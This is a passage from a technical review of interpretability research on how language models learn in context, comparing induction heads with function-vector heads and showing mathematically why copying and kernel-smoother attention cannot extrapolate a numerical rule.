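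Ablations are harder to interpret in models with MLP layers, because in-context learning may come from attention and MLP layers working together. Olsson and colleagues did not ablate heads in their full-scale models, because the compute needed for a complete set of ablations grows faster than model size. For these models they relied partly on continuity with smaller ones. Large and small models go through the same phase change, reach similar in-context learning scores and form induction heads, so the simplest assumption is that they use the same mechanism. They think the most serious alternative is that larger models have room for other kinds of heads that work together, form at the same time as induction heads and contribute more to in-context learning.

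The table gives their own ratings of the six lines of evidence for the claim that induction heads perform most in-context learning.

| Evidence | Small models without MLP layers | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads form when the score rises | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Changing the architecture shifts both | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
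| Removing induction heads lowers the score | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | No test |
| Some induction heads match abstract patterns | No rating | No rating | Plausibility |
| The known mechanism should produce learning | Weak, mechanistic | No rating | No rating |
| Large models resemble small ones | No rating | No rating | Analogy |

### Ablations in larger language models

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, ran the missing ablations on Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They also measured accuracy on tasks with examples in the prompt, so their results concern the other meaning of in-context learning. They ranked the heads by prefix-matching score and replaced the output of each head in the top 1% (about ten of Llama-3-8B's 1,024 heads) or 3% with its average over ordinary text. As a control, they ablated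 the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

In several tasks, the model had to label sequences "Foo" or "Bar" according to a hidden pattern. In three of them, "Foo" meant that a string of letters followed a rule and "Bar" meant that the letters were random. In another, the two labels stood for different kinds of word pair, such as a fruit followed by an animal. Crosbie and Shutova also tried a narrower intervention, attention knockout, which left the induction heads in place but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed something similar to the current token. The accuracies below are for Llama-3-8B with ten examples, where guessing would give 50%.

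| Task | Full model | 3% of heads ablated, by induction score | Induction attention blocked in those heads | 3% of heads ablated at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition, such as X H X H | 91.3% | 51.5% | 58.7% | 79.7% |
| Recursion, such as V D D D | 91.5% | 52.9% | 58.9% | 84.6% |
| Centre-embedding, such as X B V B X | 80.4% | 50.7% | 52.3% | 71.5% |
| Word pairs, such as "grape shark" | 99.4% | 69.4% | 82.2% | 98.3% |

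Ablating 1% of the heads reduced accuracy on the repetition task to 59.7%. Crosbie and Shutova report that on ordinary language tasks, the ablated models benefited little from their examples.

The word-pair task is the best test of fuzzy induction. When the model had to label "mango shark", the prompt contained no other pair beginning with "mango", so the model had to match categories instead of words. Blocking induction attention lowered the score on this task by 17 points, while removing the heads lowered it by 30. On the letter tasks, blocking produced more than four-fifths of the drop caused by removal. The induction pattern therefore explains most of what these heads contribute to the letter tasks, but they seem to do something else as well when the model has to match by meaning.

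The results don't rule out that these heads do more for a task than copy. Crosbie and Shutova selected heads by their attention patterns on random text and did not separate out any that also carry a representation of the task. The labels also appeared in the prompt, so a head could supply the right answer by copying it.

### Choosing among several continuations

Literal induction is weak when a token has had several different continuations. In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could overcome this weakness. They arranged a small set of random tokens in several fixed orders, such as a b c, b c a and c b a, and joined many copies of these chunks in random order. The token c comes before a in one chunk and before b in another, so the model has to identify which chunk it is in. In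 a harder version, the chunks themselves formed larger repeating groups.

Three Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, learned to predict both kinds of sequence. When Saanum and colleagues set the output of all the induction heads to zero, the two smaller models predicted no better than chance and the largest became much less accurate. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

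Some induction heads, mostly in early layers, attended to all the earlier continuations without distinguishing between them. Others, in later layers, came to attend to continuations from the right kind of chunk over the course of the prompt. The same difference appeared in ordinary English. After a passage about San Antonio and San Francisco that ended by returning to the Alamo, one of the later heads attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while an earlier head attended about equally to both.

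Saanum and colleagues traced this ability to heads that carry forward information about preceding tokens. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, they ablated one such head, which always attended to the previous token. An induction head in the next layer still attended mainly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but it almost completely lost its preference for the right chunk. The previous-token head had therefore passed on more than a single token's identity, because the residual stream at the previous position already contained information from further back.

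This extends the matching of longer sequences that Akyürek and colleagues found in models trained on artificial languages. It makes the induction account considerably more flexible, because a head that uses a wide context can choose between conflicting examples. The right answer was still always a token that had followed the current token earlier.

### A grid that copying can explain

Induction can also explain behaviour that at first looks more sophisticated. Park and colleagues reported in 2025 that a language model could build an internal map of a structure described only in its prompt. They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple" and "bird", on a four-by-four grid and gave the model only a long random walk between neighbouring words. The model learned to predict valid next steps. When they averaged its internal vectors for each word and plotted the averages in two dimensions, the points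 formed a grid. Park and colleagues concluded that the model reorganised its representations and used the resulting map to make predictions.

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) offers a simpler explanation. Every step in the walk joins two neighbours, so any word that has followed "apple" before is a valid next step from "apple". A model can therefore choose a valid next word by recalling which words followed the current one earlier, without using a map.

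To test this, Arditi ablated heads in Llama-3.1-8B and measured the total probability the model gave to valid next words. A model that spread its probability evenly over the 16 words would score about 0.2.

| Heads ablated | Probability on valid next words |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | 0.40 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | 0.30 |

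Removing the induction heads damaged the predictions but left the grid in place, so the grid was not enough for accurate prediction. Removing the previous-token heads destroyed the grid as well. Arditi suggests that these heads create the grid by accident. They add information about the previous word to the vector for the current word, and in a random walk the previous word is always a neighbour. Over many visits, each word's average vector becomes a mixture of its own vector and those of its neighbours.

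Arditi reproduced the effect with 16 random vectors by adding to each one the average of its neighbours' vectors. Random vectors with this many dimensions are almost at right angles, so their cosine similarity (0 for vectors at right angles, 1 for vectors pointing the same way) starts near 0. After mixing, two adjacent words in the middle of the grid have a similarity of about 0.4, because each now contains a quarter of the other's original vector. This was enough to produce a clear grid in the plot.

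A single round of mixing doesn't explain why the grid becomes clear only after many words, when previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt. The ablations are better evidence of how the model predicts the next word than of how the whole geometry develops. Finding an orderly representation inside a model also doesn't prove that the model uses it, and this applies to any study that finds a numerical rule represented there.

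### What makes induction heads form

Researchers have also learned more about why the phase change is so sudden. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) controlled selected activations throughout training, a method they call clamping, to see how parts of the circuit affect each other's development. They identified three parts that develop smoothly but may interact to produce the apparent jump. The simplified network of Muşat and colleagues also has three parts, which develop one after another. If a circuit works only once all its parts are in place, performance can improve suddenly without wider reorganisation of the network.

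In language models, the timing follows a simple rule. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small models with different batch sizes B (the number of sequences per update) and context sizes C (the number of tokens per sequence). They found that induction heads emerge after about

U = 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

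updates. Doubling the batch size therefore reduces the number of updates by 23%, but increases the number of tokens the model has to read by 55%. The correlation between predicted and observed token counts was 0.986 across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Model size had no significant effect.

That weakens the argument from continuity a little. Olsson and colleagues' small and large models had the same context size and processed about a million tokens per update early in training. By this rule, induction heads should have formed at about the same time in all the models, regardless of model size. The shared timing is good evidence that the same circuit forms in all of them, but we can infer little from it about what else the larger models learn to do.

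Longer contexts also make induction heads form earlier, whereas in Muşat and colleagues' model, more pairs in the context delayed them. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that a longer context makes the right match harder to find but also gives the model more text per update and more repeated word pairs to learn from. In ordinary text, the benefits seem to outweigh the added difficulty.

Induction heads need repetition in the training text to form. Aoyama and colleagues generated training text from real word-pair statistics and controlled two quantities. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the context with something after them. Reliability is the chance that the same token follows again. At a frequency of 10%, induction heads formed if reliability was at least 30%, but at a reliability of 10% they never formed, even when frequency was 90%. In fully artificial data where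 each token was independent of the one before, heads with the usual attention pattern failed to form even when both quantities were 90%, although other measures showed some induction-like behaviour.

A model learns induction because pairs of tokens recur reliably in its training text. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, calculate that about 60% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a popular collection of training text, have already appeared within the same 4,000-token context. This much repetition helps explain how a copying circuit could have such a large effect on average loss.

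### Newer tests of the hypothesis

*Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, 2026) repeats the basic ablation on eight small open models, using an artificial copying task. Removing the strongest induction head did significantly more damage than removing random heads in OPT-125M and two Pythia models, but the effect was weak or insignificant in the GPT-2 family. Removing the MLP layer at the same depth did at least as much damage as removing the head. In Pythia-70M, the in-context learning score fell by 2.16 without the MLP layer and by 1.41 without the head.

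The comparison shows that copying in these models needs more than attention heads, which studies of models without MLP layers could not have found. It doesn't show that MLP layers perform induction, because an MLP layer is much larger than a single head, and later layers may depend on its output for reasons unrelated to copying. The weak effect in GPT-2 is also hard to interpret, because other induction heads may take over when one is missing.

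Godey and Artzi took a different approach and built copying into the model's output. Their models have an extra module that assigns probabilities to positions in the context and predicts the tokens found there. The model also calculates a weight λ between 0 and 1, and its final prediction is

p = (1 − λ) × p_ordinary + λ × p_copy.

They trained models with and without the copying module, with up to 1.7 billion parameters. When tested on a short sequence of random tokens repeated once, the largest models with the module had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in the ordinary ones. The models with the module still copied better. At a length of 2,048 tokens, an ordinary model with full attention predicted the repeated half worse than a uniform guess, while its counterpart with the module predicted it almost perfectly.

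The number of induction heads is therefore a poor guide to how well a model uses its context. But a model with the module still needs induction. To point to the B that followed an earlier A, the module needs a vector at B that records the preceding A, which the rest of the network still has to supply. The module seems to take over the final steps of the circuit.

With full attention, the module also raised the score on the example-based tasks of a long-context benchmark from 20.7 to 28.3. Better copying may not be the main reason for this gain. Most of the module's overall benefit disappeared when Godey and Artzi stopped it from sending training signals back to the rest of the network. The module also improved predictions for tokens that the model did not copy.

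The training method can also change how much a model relies on induction heads. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary 36-layer model with two alternatives trained on the same 100 billion tokens. One started with four layers and grew by repeatedly duplicating some of its layers, and the copies then trained separately. The other ran the same block of eight layers twice in each pass. Both gained more from a longer context than the ordinary model did. With eight worked examples, the grown model scored about seven percentage points higher on school mathematics problems.

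Ten of the grown model's twelve strongest induction heads descended from two induction heads in the original four-layer network. When Kapl and colleagues ablated larger shares of the induction heads, the grown and looped models lost more than the ordinary one, both in accuracy on tasks with examples and in how much their predictions improved from early to late tokens. This supports a causal role for induction heads in both kinds of in-context learning, and shows that the transformer architecture does not fix the size of that role. In all three models, however, removing heads that carry a representation of the task reduced accuracy on the tasks more than removing induction heads did.

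### How much of in-context learning the evidence covers

The case is strong if in-context learning means that loss falls at later positions in the context. Induction heads account for almost all of this fall in small models without MLP layers. Kapl and colleagues' ablations provide causal evidence in models of up to about three billion parameters, where removing induction heads did more damage at later positions. Yin and Steinhardt's ablations of 12 language models also support the case. None of these experiments establishes Olsson and colleagues' proposal that induction heads produce most of the effect in the largest models, but no rival mechanism has comparable support.

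The evidence applies less well to learning tasks from examples, partly because the loss measure captures so little of that ability. Olsson and colleagues found about the same score, 0.4 nats, in a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model. The larger model predicted every token better, but it gained most of its advantage within the first ten tokens. The ability to learn from examples grows with model size, so a score that is about the same for both models cannot be tracking it. An explanation of the score may therefore leave much of task learning unexplained.

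Task learning also appears to develop differently. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi et al. trained models that had to infer a task from examples before answering. The models learned in several phases, each with its own circuit, instead of the single phase change that accompanies induction heads.

Crosbie and Shutova's experiments remain good evidence that induction heads are necessary for some in-context learning tasks. But in those experiments, and in the sequences that Saanum and colleagues used, the correct answer was always a token in the prompt. Success at choosing between "Foo" and "Bar" is weak evidence that the same heads could produce 15 from examples whose answers are 5, 7 and 11.

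## The case that heads carrying the task matter more

A prompt can teach a model a task without containing the answer. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a language model can answer "Cairo". An induction head could copy "Athens" or "Beijing" from this prompt, but not "Cairo". The model learned Egypt's capital in training, and the examples only show that it should name a capital. In 2023, two teams independently found that language models gather this kind of information about the task into a single vector, which researchers can take from one prompt and insert into another.

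### Extracting a task from a prompt

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", where the answer is "Yellow". They wanted to separate working out the rule from applying it to corn, so they proceeded as follows:

1. Run the model on the examples followed by a dummy input, "Plum →", so that nothing it computes can depend on corn.
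2. Save the residual stream at the last arrow, at a layer partway through the network.
3. Run the model on "Corn →" alone, and put the saved vector in place of the residual stream at the arrow, at the same layer.

They called the saved vector a task vector. Across 18 tasks and models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, this procedure kept about 80–90% of the accuracy the models had with examples in the prompt. With neither examples nor a vector, the models reached only 10–20%. A task vector can also override the examples. When the examples in the prompt gave the next letter of the alphabet but the inserted vector came from a capitalisation task, the model capitalised the letter 77% of the time.

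Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that supply this information. For antonyms, their method works like this:

1. Run the model on many prompts with examples of antonyms, keep the prompts it completes correctly, and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the pairs no longer show any relationship, and run the model again.
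3. In this second run, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the correct antonym rises.
4. Repeat this for every head and many other tasks, and select the heads with the largest average effect.
5. Add together the selected heads' average outputs on antonym prompts.

The result is the function vector for antonyms. If H is the set of selected heads and āₕ is the average output of head h on prompts for the task, then

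v = Σ āₕ, summed over the heads h in H.

The team used ten of the 448 heads in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. They then added the vector to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the network. The table gives the average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, capitals and English–French translation.

| Model | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples plus vector | No examples | No examples plus vector |
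|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These figures count only inputs that the model answered correctly when it had ten proper examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores. The vectors also work in ordinary sentences. GPT-J normally continues "When you think of Netherlands," with tulips and windmills, but with the capital-city vector it wrote "you think of Amsterdam".

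A function vector does more than make a set of likely answers more probable. Converted directly into logits, the capital-city vector does favour tokens such as "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris". But Todd and colleagues built other vectors that favoured the same top 100 tokens to the same degree, and these worked less well. Accuracy without examples fell from 83.2% to 58.1% for capitals and from 48.2% to 4.8% for antonyms. A function vector also has little effect when added in the last layers, which suggests that later layers have to process it further to produce an answer.

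### Comparing the two kinds of head

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with the heads that supply function vectors in seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B, ranging from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave every head an induction score, which measured prefix matching on repeated random tokens, and a function-vector score, which was the effect that Todd and colleagues measured, averaged over a set of tasks. They counted the top 2% of heads on each score as induction heads and function-vector heads, respectively.

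In seven of the twelve models, no head belonged to both groups, and in the others the overlap was 5–15%. But the two scores were correlated. In most models, function-vector heads had induction scores at around the 90th to 95th percentile, and induction heads ranked about as high on function-vector scores. Removing the heads with the highest induction scores may therefore also remove some that carry the task.

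Yin and Steinhardt first ablated the top 1% to 20% of heads by each score, replacing their outputs with averages. They measured accuracy with ten examples on 19 tasks not used for scoring. Removing function-vector heads did the most damage, followed by removing induction heads and then random ones. They then repeated the experiment, sparing the top function-vector heads when they ablated induction heads, and vice versa.

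| Heads removed | Accuracy with ten examples | Fall in loss from the 50th to the 500th token |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads, sparing function-vector heads | About the same as removing random heads in models above one billion parameters | Larger effect in models above 345 million parameters |
| Function-vector heads, sparing induction heads | Large drop, especially in larger models | Smaller effect, though the gap narrows with model size |

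In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, both kinds of head had similar effects on accuracy. This helps explain why earlier research on small models attributed a larger role to induction heads.

The correlation between the scores may also explain some of the damage in Crosbie and Shutova's experiments, even where they only blocked attention, because function-vector heads attend mainly to the answers in the examples. They often do this as an induction head would.

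The comparison is somewhat biased towards function-vector heads, because their score measures how much a head helps with tasks like those in the test, while the induction score measures only where a head attends in random text. Testing on new tasks reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. The experiment is better evidence that pure induction heads are dispensable for these tasks than that function vectors are the whole mechanism.

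### Whether induction has to come first

Induction heads might still be needed during training, even if the finished model relies on something else. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads in the Pythia models appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, while function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000 and kept getting stronger. Accuracy on tasks with examples began to rise about when induction heads formed.

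Many of the heads that became function-vector heads started out with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the other direction. They suggest that induction may be a stepping stone, because a head that already finds earlier answers could later learn to extract what those answers have in common. Removing function-vector heads with low induction scores also did substantial damage. That is hard to explain if, alternatively, these heads perform both functions and their induction scores fall only because their attention becomes more varied. The stepping-stone account can't explain every function-vector head, though, because some never had high induction scores.

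Sahin and colleagues tested the idea by training a one-billion-parameter model with a loss that rewarded copying much less. Whenever a pair of adjacent tokens had already appeared in the context, they left the pair's second token out of the loss. This removed 31.7% of the training signal, and accuracy at repeating random sequences ended up 66% lower than in an ordinary model. Leaving out the same number of tokens at random had almost no effect on copying in the first 5,000 steps.

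The team then measured accuracy on 34 tasks, such as naming capitals and translating words, with five examples each. The ordinary model scored 20.6% and the model trained to copy less scored 19.5%. In some tasks the right answer could appear among the examples by chance. When the team prevented this, the ordinary model scored 15.1% and the model trained to copy less scored 22.1%. Both models developed the ability at similar points in training. Function-vector heads still developed in the model that copied less, and its performance still depended on them.

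This is good evidence that a model can learn such tasks without first developing many strong induction heads. Induction may still play a smaller role, because one head in the altered model had a matching score above 80%, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. The main comparison also used only one training run for each model, although two more seeds and a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

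### Training on tasks that copying cannot solve

Minegishi et al. studied how a small transformer learns to use examples when it can't copy the answer. Their model had two attention layers followed by a small MLP. They created three tasks, each a different random assignment of 32 labels to 64 classes of item. The model saw four items with their labels from one task, then a new item from a class not among the examples. It had to infer the task from the examples and recall that task's label for the new item.

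With one attention head per layer, the model learned this in three phases:

| Phase | Information the model uses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only the new item | 30–40% |
| 2 | The new item and the example labels, but not which item each label belongs to | About 75% |
| 3 | The new item and the complete item–label pairs | 100% |

In phase 1 the model can do little better than guess among the three tasks. It is less obvious why the labels alone should help so much in phase 2. Minegishi et al. explain this with a simpler version that has two tasks, and K items that each have their own label. The new item then has two possible labels, one from each task. If one of them already appears in the examples, it belongs to another item, so the correct answer must be the other one. With four examples, this happens with probability 4/(K − 1), and otherwise the model has to guess. Its expected accuracy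 is therefore

½ + ½ × 4/(K − 1),

or about 79% when K is 8. Models restricted to this circuit matched the predicted accuracy almost exactly.

In phase 3, heads in the first layer combine each item with its label, much as a previous-token head does in the induction circuit. The second layer then gathers information from all the pairs instead of retrieving one label. Learning to copy could therefore give a model the first half of this circuit, which offers some support for the stepping-stone account. Minegishi et al. found the same order of attention patterns in GPT-2 XL on a sentiment task, where labels attend to their reviews in early layers and the final token attends to labels in later ones. They did not intervene on these patterns, so the evidence is only suggestive.

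Copying can't solve the three tasks, but the model already has all three assignments stored in its weights. The examples only have to indicate which one to use, so the model doesn't have to learn a new rule from its prompt. In contrast, a prompt for y = 2x + 3 might be the first time a model has seen that combination of coefficients.

### Recognising a task and learning it

Language models use their examples both to recognise the possible answers, such as "positive" and "negative", and to learn which inputs go with which answer. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) call these task recognition and task learning in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, following earlier experiments by Pan and colleagues in which changing the examples affected the two separately.

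They identified recognition heads and learning heads using the directions in the residual stream that raise the logits of the possible answers. A recognition head writes a large vector within the space these directions span. A learning head's output within this space points towards the correct answer and away from the others.

They then removed the top 3% of each kind of head in Llama 3 8B and averaged the results over seven text-classification datasets. Without the recognition heads, the share of predictions that were valid labels fell from almost 100% to about 20%. Without the learning heads, that share fell by only about 10%, but accuracy fell by about 30% because the model was worse at choosing among the labels.

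Induction heads overlapped mainly with recognition heads, and removing either type did similar damage. This suggests a larger role for induction heads than Yin and Steinhardt's ablations do, but the two results are compatible because Yang and colleagues used classification tasks with the labels in the prompt and did not exclude function-vector heads when they removed induction heads.

The distinction also affects what we can conclude from a successful function vector. When Yang and colleagues inserted vectors into classification prompts without examples, vectors built from recognition heads restored most of the lost accuracy, and vectors built from learning heads helped much less. In a task with two possible answers, a vector can therefore raise accuracy a great deal just by making the model choose one of them. The learning heads' vectors worked better for writing film reviews with a given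 sentiment. For a numerical rule, recognition would amount to knowing that the answer is a number, while getting 15 instead of 14 would depend on learning.

### How examples combine

If a function vector represents the task, each example should contribute something to it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, measured these contributions, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. They let the final token attend to only one example and the new input, and recorded the function vector it produced. Repeating this for each of the n examples gave the vectors v₁ to vₙ. They then tested whether a weighted sum of these could reproduce the vector from the complete prompt:

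v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

The weights depended on an example's position in the prompt but were the same for every prompt in a batch. The average cosine similarity between the sum and the actual vector was at least 0.925. Inserting the sum into prompts without examples also reproduced most of the actual vector's effect on accuracy.

Some examples identify the task more clearly than others. In a past-tense task, "cut → cut" is also consistent with copying the word, but "go → went" is not. The team built prompts with about two ambiguous examples for every clear one, and found that function-vector heads attended more to the clear ones. This preference was stronger when the examples could exchange information through attention in earlier layers. In one past-tense experiment with ten examples, the three clear ones received 32% of the attention when the team blocked this exchange and 61% when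 they allowed it. The exchange also improved the function vector, mostly by changing where the heads attended rather than what they read from each example.

The heads favour examples that help identify the task, whereas matching and averaging would favour those whose inputs resemble the new one. Wang and colleagues point out that theories based on matching usually concern continuous problems such as linear regression, while research on language models has mostly used discrete tasks like theirs. Their result is therefore evidence against matching as a general account of in-context learning, but it doesn't show how a language model weighs numerical examples.

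### What a function vector leaves unexplained

A function vector shows where a model carries information about a task, but not how the model computes that information from the examples or how later layers use it. Hendel and colleagues say they explain neither step.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) shows how much accuracy can depend on later components. Adding a function vector to Gemma 2 2B raised accuracy on the pattern ABA from 1% to 86% without any examples. With nine retrieval heads ablated, accuracy with the vector was only 13%. The vector still carried the rule, but the model could no longer use it to find the answer.

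For capitals, the later layers can look up a fact that the model learned in training. For y = 2x + 3, they would have to multiply the new input by 2 and add 3, and the vector would have to specify both numbers. The extraction method could show that such a vector exists without showing how the model found the 2 and the 3.

The additive result does not rule this out. No single pair determines the line, since 1 → 5 is consistent with y = 2x + 3, y = x + 4 and many other rules. But least squares needs only the number of examples and four totals, to which each pair contributes separately. For the pairs 1 → 5, 2 → 7 and 4 → 11, these are

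Σx = 7, Σy = 23, Σxy = 63 and Σx² = 21.

The slope is then

(3 × 63 − 7 × 23) / (3 × 21 − 7²) = 28 / 14 = 2.

A sum of vectors from separate examples could in principle carry these totals, but the model would still have to multiply, subtract and divide afterwards. A rule that only adds a constant is easier, because each pair reveals the constant by itself. The experiments on words do not test whether language models do either.

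*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) uses a task closer to learning a numerical rule. Wang gave three Pythia models four pairs of digits, labelled A or B according to a hidden rule, such as whether the digits add up to more than 7, and had them label a fifth. Some of the heads that responded to the example labels supported the correct answer, while others opposed it. In the 410-million-parameter model, removing the supporting heads lowered the log-probability of the right label relative to the wrong one by 0.25 nats, and removing the opposing heads raised it by 0.29. Removing both groups had almost no net effect, so removing all the task-sensitive heads together can hide large contributions.

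The answer was still one of two letters that the model could copy from the prompt. The 410-million-parameter model also chose correctly only 54.6% of the time, or 61.4% without the opposing heads, so it had learned little of the rule.

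## Why copying cannot supply a new number, and how far matching goes

The rule y = 2x + 3 fits the examples 1 → 5, 2 → 7 and 4 → 11, and gives 23 when x is 10. The number 23 is not in the prompt, so a head that only copies cannot produce it. The reason differs slightly between language models, which choose tokens, and models trained only on regression, which output real numbers.

### Copying a token

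Suppose that every number is a single token. If a pure copying head adds c to a token's logit when that token receives all the attention, then it adds to the logit of any token t

Δ(t) = c × (total attention on positions that contain t).

The head adds zero to the logit of 23, wherever it attends. It makes 23 less likely, because it raises the logits of other tokens and softmax probabilities depend on the differences between logits. Suppose that 5, 7, 11 and 23 start with a probability of 25% each, that c is 4, and that the head gives the three example outputs, 5, 7 and 11, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 of its attention. Their logits rise by 0.8, 1.2 and 2.0, and the probability of 23 falls to 7%. Adding more copying heads doesn't help, because each of them also adds zero to the logit of 23. Fuzzy induction doesn't help either if it only changes where a head attends and the copied token still comes from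 the prompt.

A copying head can't produce a number between two others either. When x is 3, the right answer is 9, halfway between 7 and 11. A head that attends equally to "7" and "11" makes both of those tokens more likely, but not "9".

### Averaging real numbers

A model that handles numbers as real values can do a little better. Suppose a head gives the example outputs yᵢ attention weights wᵢ, and the model uses the result as its prediction:

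ŷ = Σᵢ wᵢyᵢ

Softmax weights are never negative and sum to one. Replacing every yᵢ with the largest output therefore cannot lower the weighted sum, so ŷ is at most the largest output. By the same reasoning, it is at least the smallest. With the outputs 5, 7 and 11, the prediction must lie between 5 and 11 for every query.

The head can now answer 9 when x is 3 by splitting its attention equally between 7 and 11. When x is 10, its closest possible answer is 11, which is 12 too low. The gap is at least 2x − 8 for any x above 4, so it is at least 192 when x is 100.

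### From an induction head to a kernel smoother

The same circuit that completes repeated text can compute a weighted average of the example outputs. In a prompt that lists x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on, then a new input x, the previous-token head adds information about xᵢ to the key at yᵢ. The induction head can then weight each yᵢ by how well xᵢ matches x. If similar numbers have similar vectors, the match can be partial, as in fuzzy induction.

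Let q be the query vector for x, and let kᵢ be the key vector at the position of yᵢ. With a scaling factor τ, the attention weights are

wᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/τ).

The dot product can be rewritten in terms of distance:

q·kᵢ = ½(|q|² + |kᵢ|² − |q − kᵢ|²).

If all the keys have the same length, the first two terms are the same for every example and cancel from the weights. This leaves

wᵢ = exp(−|q − kᵢ|²/2τ) / Σⱼ exp(−|q − kⱼ|²/2τ).

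The weight now depends only on how close the new input is to each example. Writing K(x, xᵢ) for the exponential on top, the head's output is

ŷ(x) = Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)yᵢ / Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ).

This is a kernel smoother with kernel K, known in statistics as the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, from 1964. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes it as an early precursor of attention. The square root of τ is the bandwidth, which sets how close two inputs must be to count as similar. The smoother copies the output of the nearest example as the bandwidth shrinks to zero, and its prediction approaches the plain average of all the outputs as the bandwidth grows.

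Without the assumption of equal lengths, the closest input may not get the most attention. If each key were the number xᵢ, for example, the score would be x·xᵢ/τ, and any positive query would attend most to the largest input, however far away it was. Bao, Vattikuti and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Redundancies in Time Series Foundation Models*, call the assumption unrealistic for models that do not normalise their queries and keys. They show that without it, the kernel gains an extra factor that favours some examples whatever the query is. The result is still a weighted average of the example outputs, so it cannot fall outside their range.

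Training can also shape the kernel. A classical smoother measures only the distance between inputs, but *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) points out that attention can use the outputs to learn which differences between inputs matter. *In-Context Learning with Transformers* (2024) describes how the bandwidth also comes to reflect how fast the functions in the training data vary. For example, if the functions are all constant and the outputs are noisy, averaging all the outputs equally works best.

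### Interpolation and extrapolation

The table shows what a kernel smoother predicts from the three examples, using K = exp(−(x − xᵢ)²/2h²), where h is the bandwidth.

| Query x | Rule 2x + 3 | Smoother, h = 1 | Smoother, h = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5.79 | 7.17 |
| 3 | 9 | 8.60 | 7.81 |
| 4 | 11 | 10.47 | 8.16 |
| 10 | 23 | 11.00 | 9.97 |

With the narrower bandwidth, the smoother comes close to the rule between the examples. It is less accurate at x = 1, even though the prompt contains that exact input, because both other examples have larger outputs and pull the average up. At x = 10, all the examples lie on one side, so the prediction is almost a copy of the nearest output. Widening the bandwidth makes this prediction worse, because it gives more weight to the smaller outputs.

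Zuo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Local Linear Attention*, analyse this boundary bias and propose a form of attention that avoids it. For each query, their method fits a straight line to the examples, giving closer ones more weight, and reads off the line's value at the query. Here it gives exactly 23. Its prediction is also a weighted sum of the outputs. If the three examples count equally in the fit, the sum is

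(−13/7) × 5 + (−3/14) × 7 + (43/14) × 11 = 23.

The weights sum to one, but two of them are negative, which softmax cannot produce. Any other set of weights that sums to one and gives 23 must also include a negative weight, because otherwise the result could not exceed 11.

Kernel smoothers also weaken as the number of inputs grows. In high dimensions, examples are far apart and more queries fall near the edge of the data. Zuo and colleagues show that for functions that are steep at the boundary, the squared error of a smoother with the best bandwidth shrinks with the number of examples n and the number of inputs d as

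n^(−3/(d + 3)).

To halve the error with d inputs, the smoother needs 2^((d + 3)/3) times as many examples. That is about 2.5 times as many with one input and about 200 times as many with twenty. Fitting local lines instead reduces the factor for twenty inputs to 64. If the rule is linear and has twenty inputs, 21 noise-free examples are generally enough to determine it exactly.

A smoother has the advantage of requiring very few assumptions. When the true function is not linear, even the best single line has an error that more examples cannot remove, whereas the smoother's error falls to zero as the number of examples grows. Matching is therefore a sensible method for a model that sees many examples of an unfamiliar but smooth function.

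### Ways around the limit

The limit applies when a head copies whole numbers and the model uses the head's output directly as its answer. A real transformer can get around this limit in several ways.

A model that writes numbers digit by digit could produce a new number by copying its digits separately. When x is 6, it could take "1" from 11 and "5" from 5, and answer 15. This would not work for 23, because the digit 3 appears nowhere in the prompt. Even for 15, copying doesn't explain how the model chooses "1" and then "5" instead of, say, "1" and then "7".

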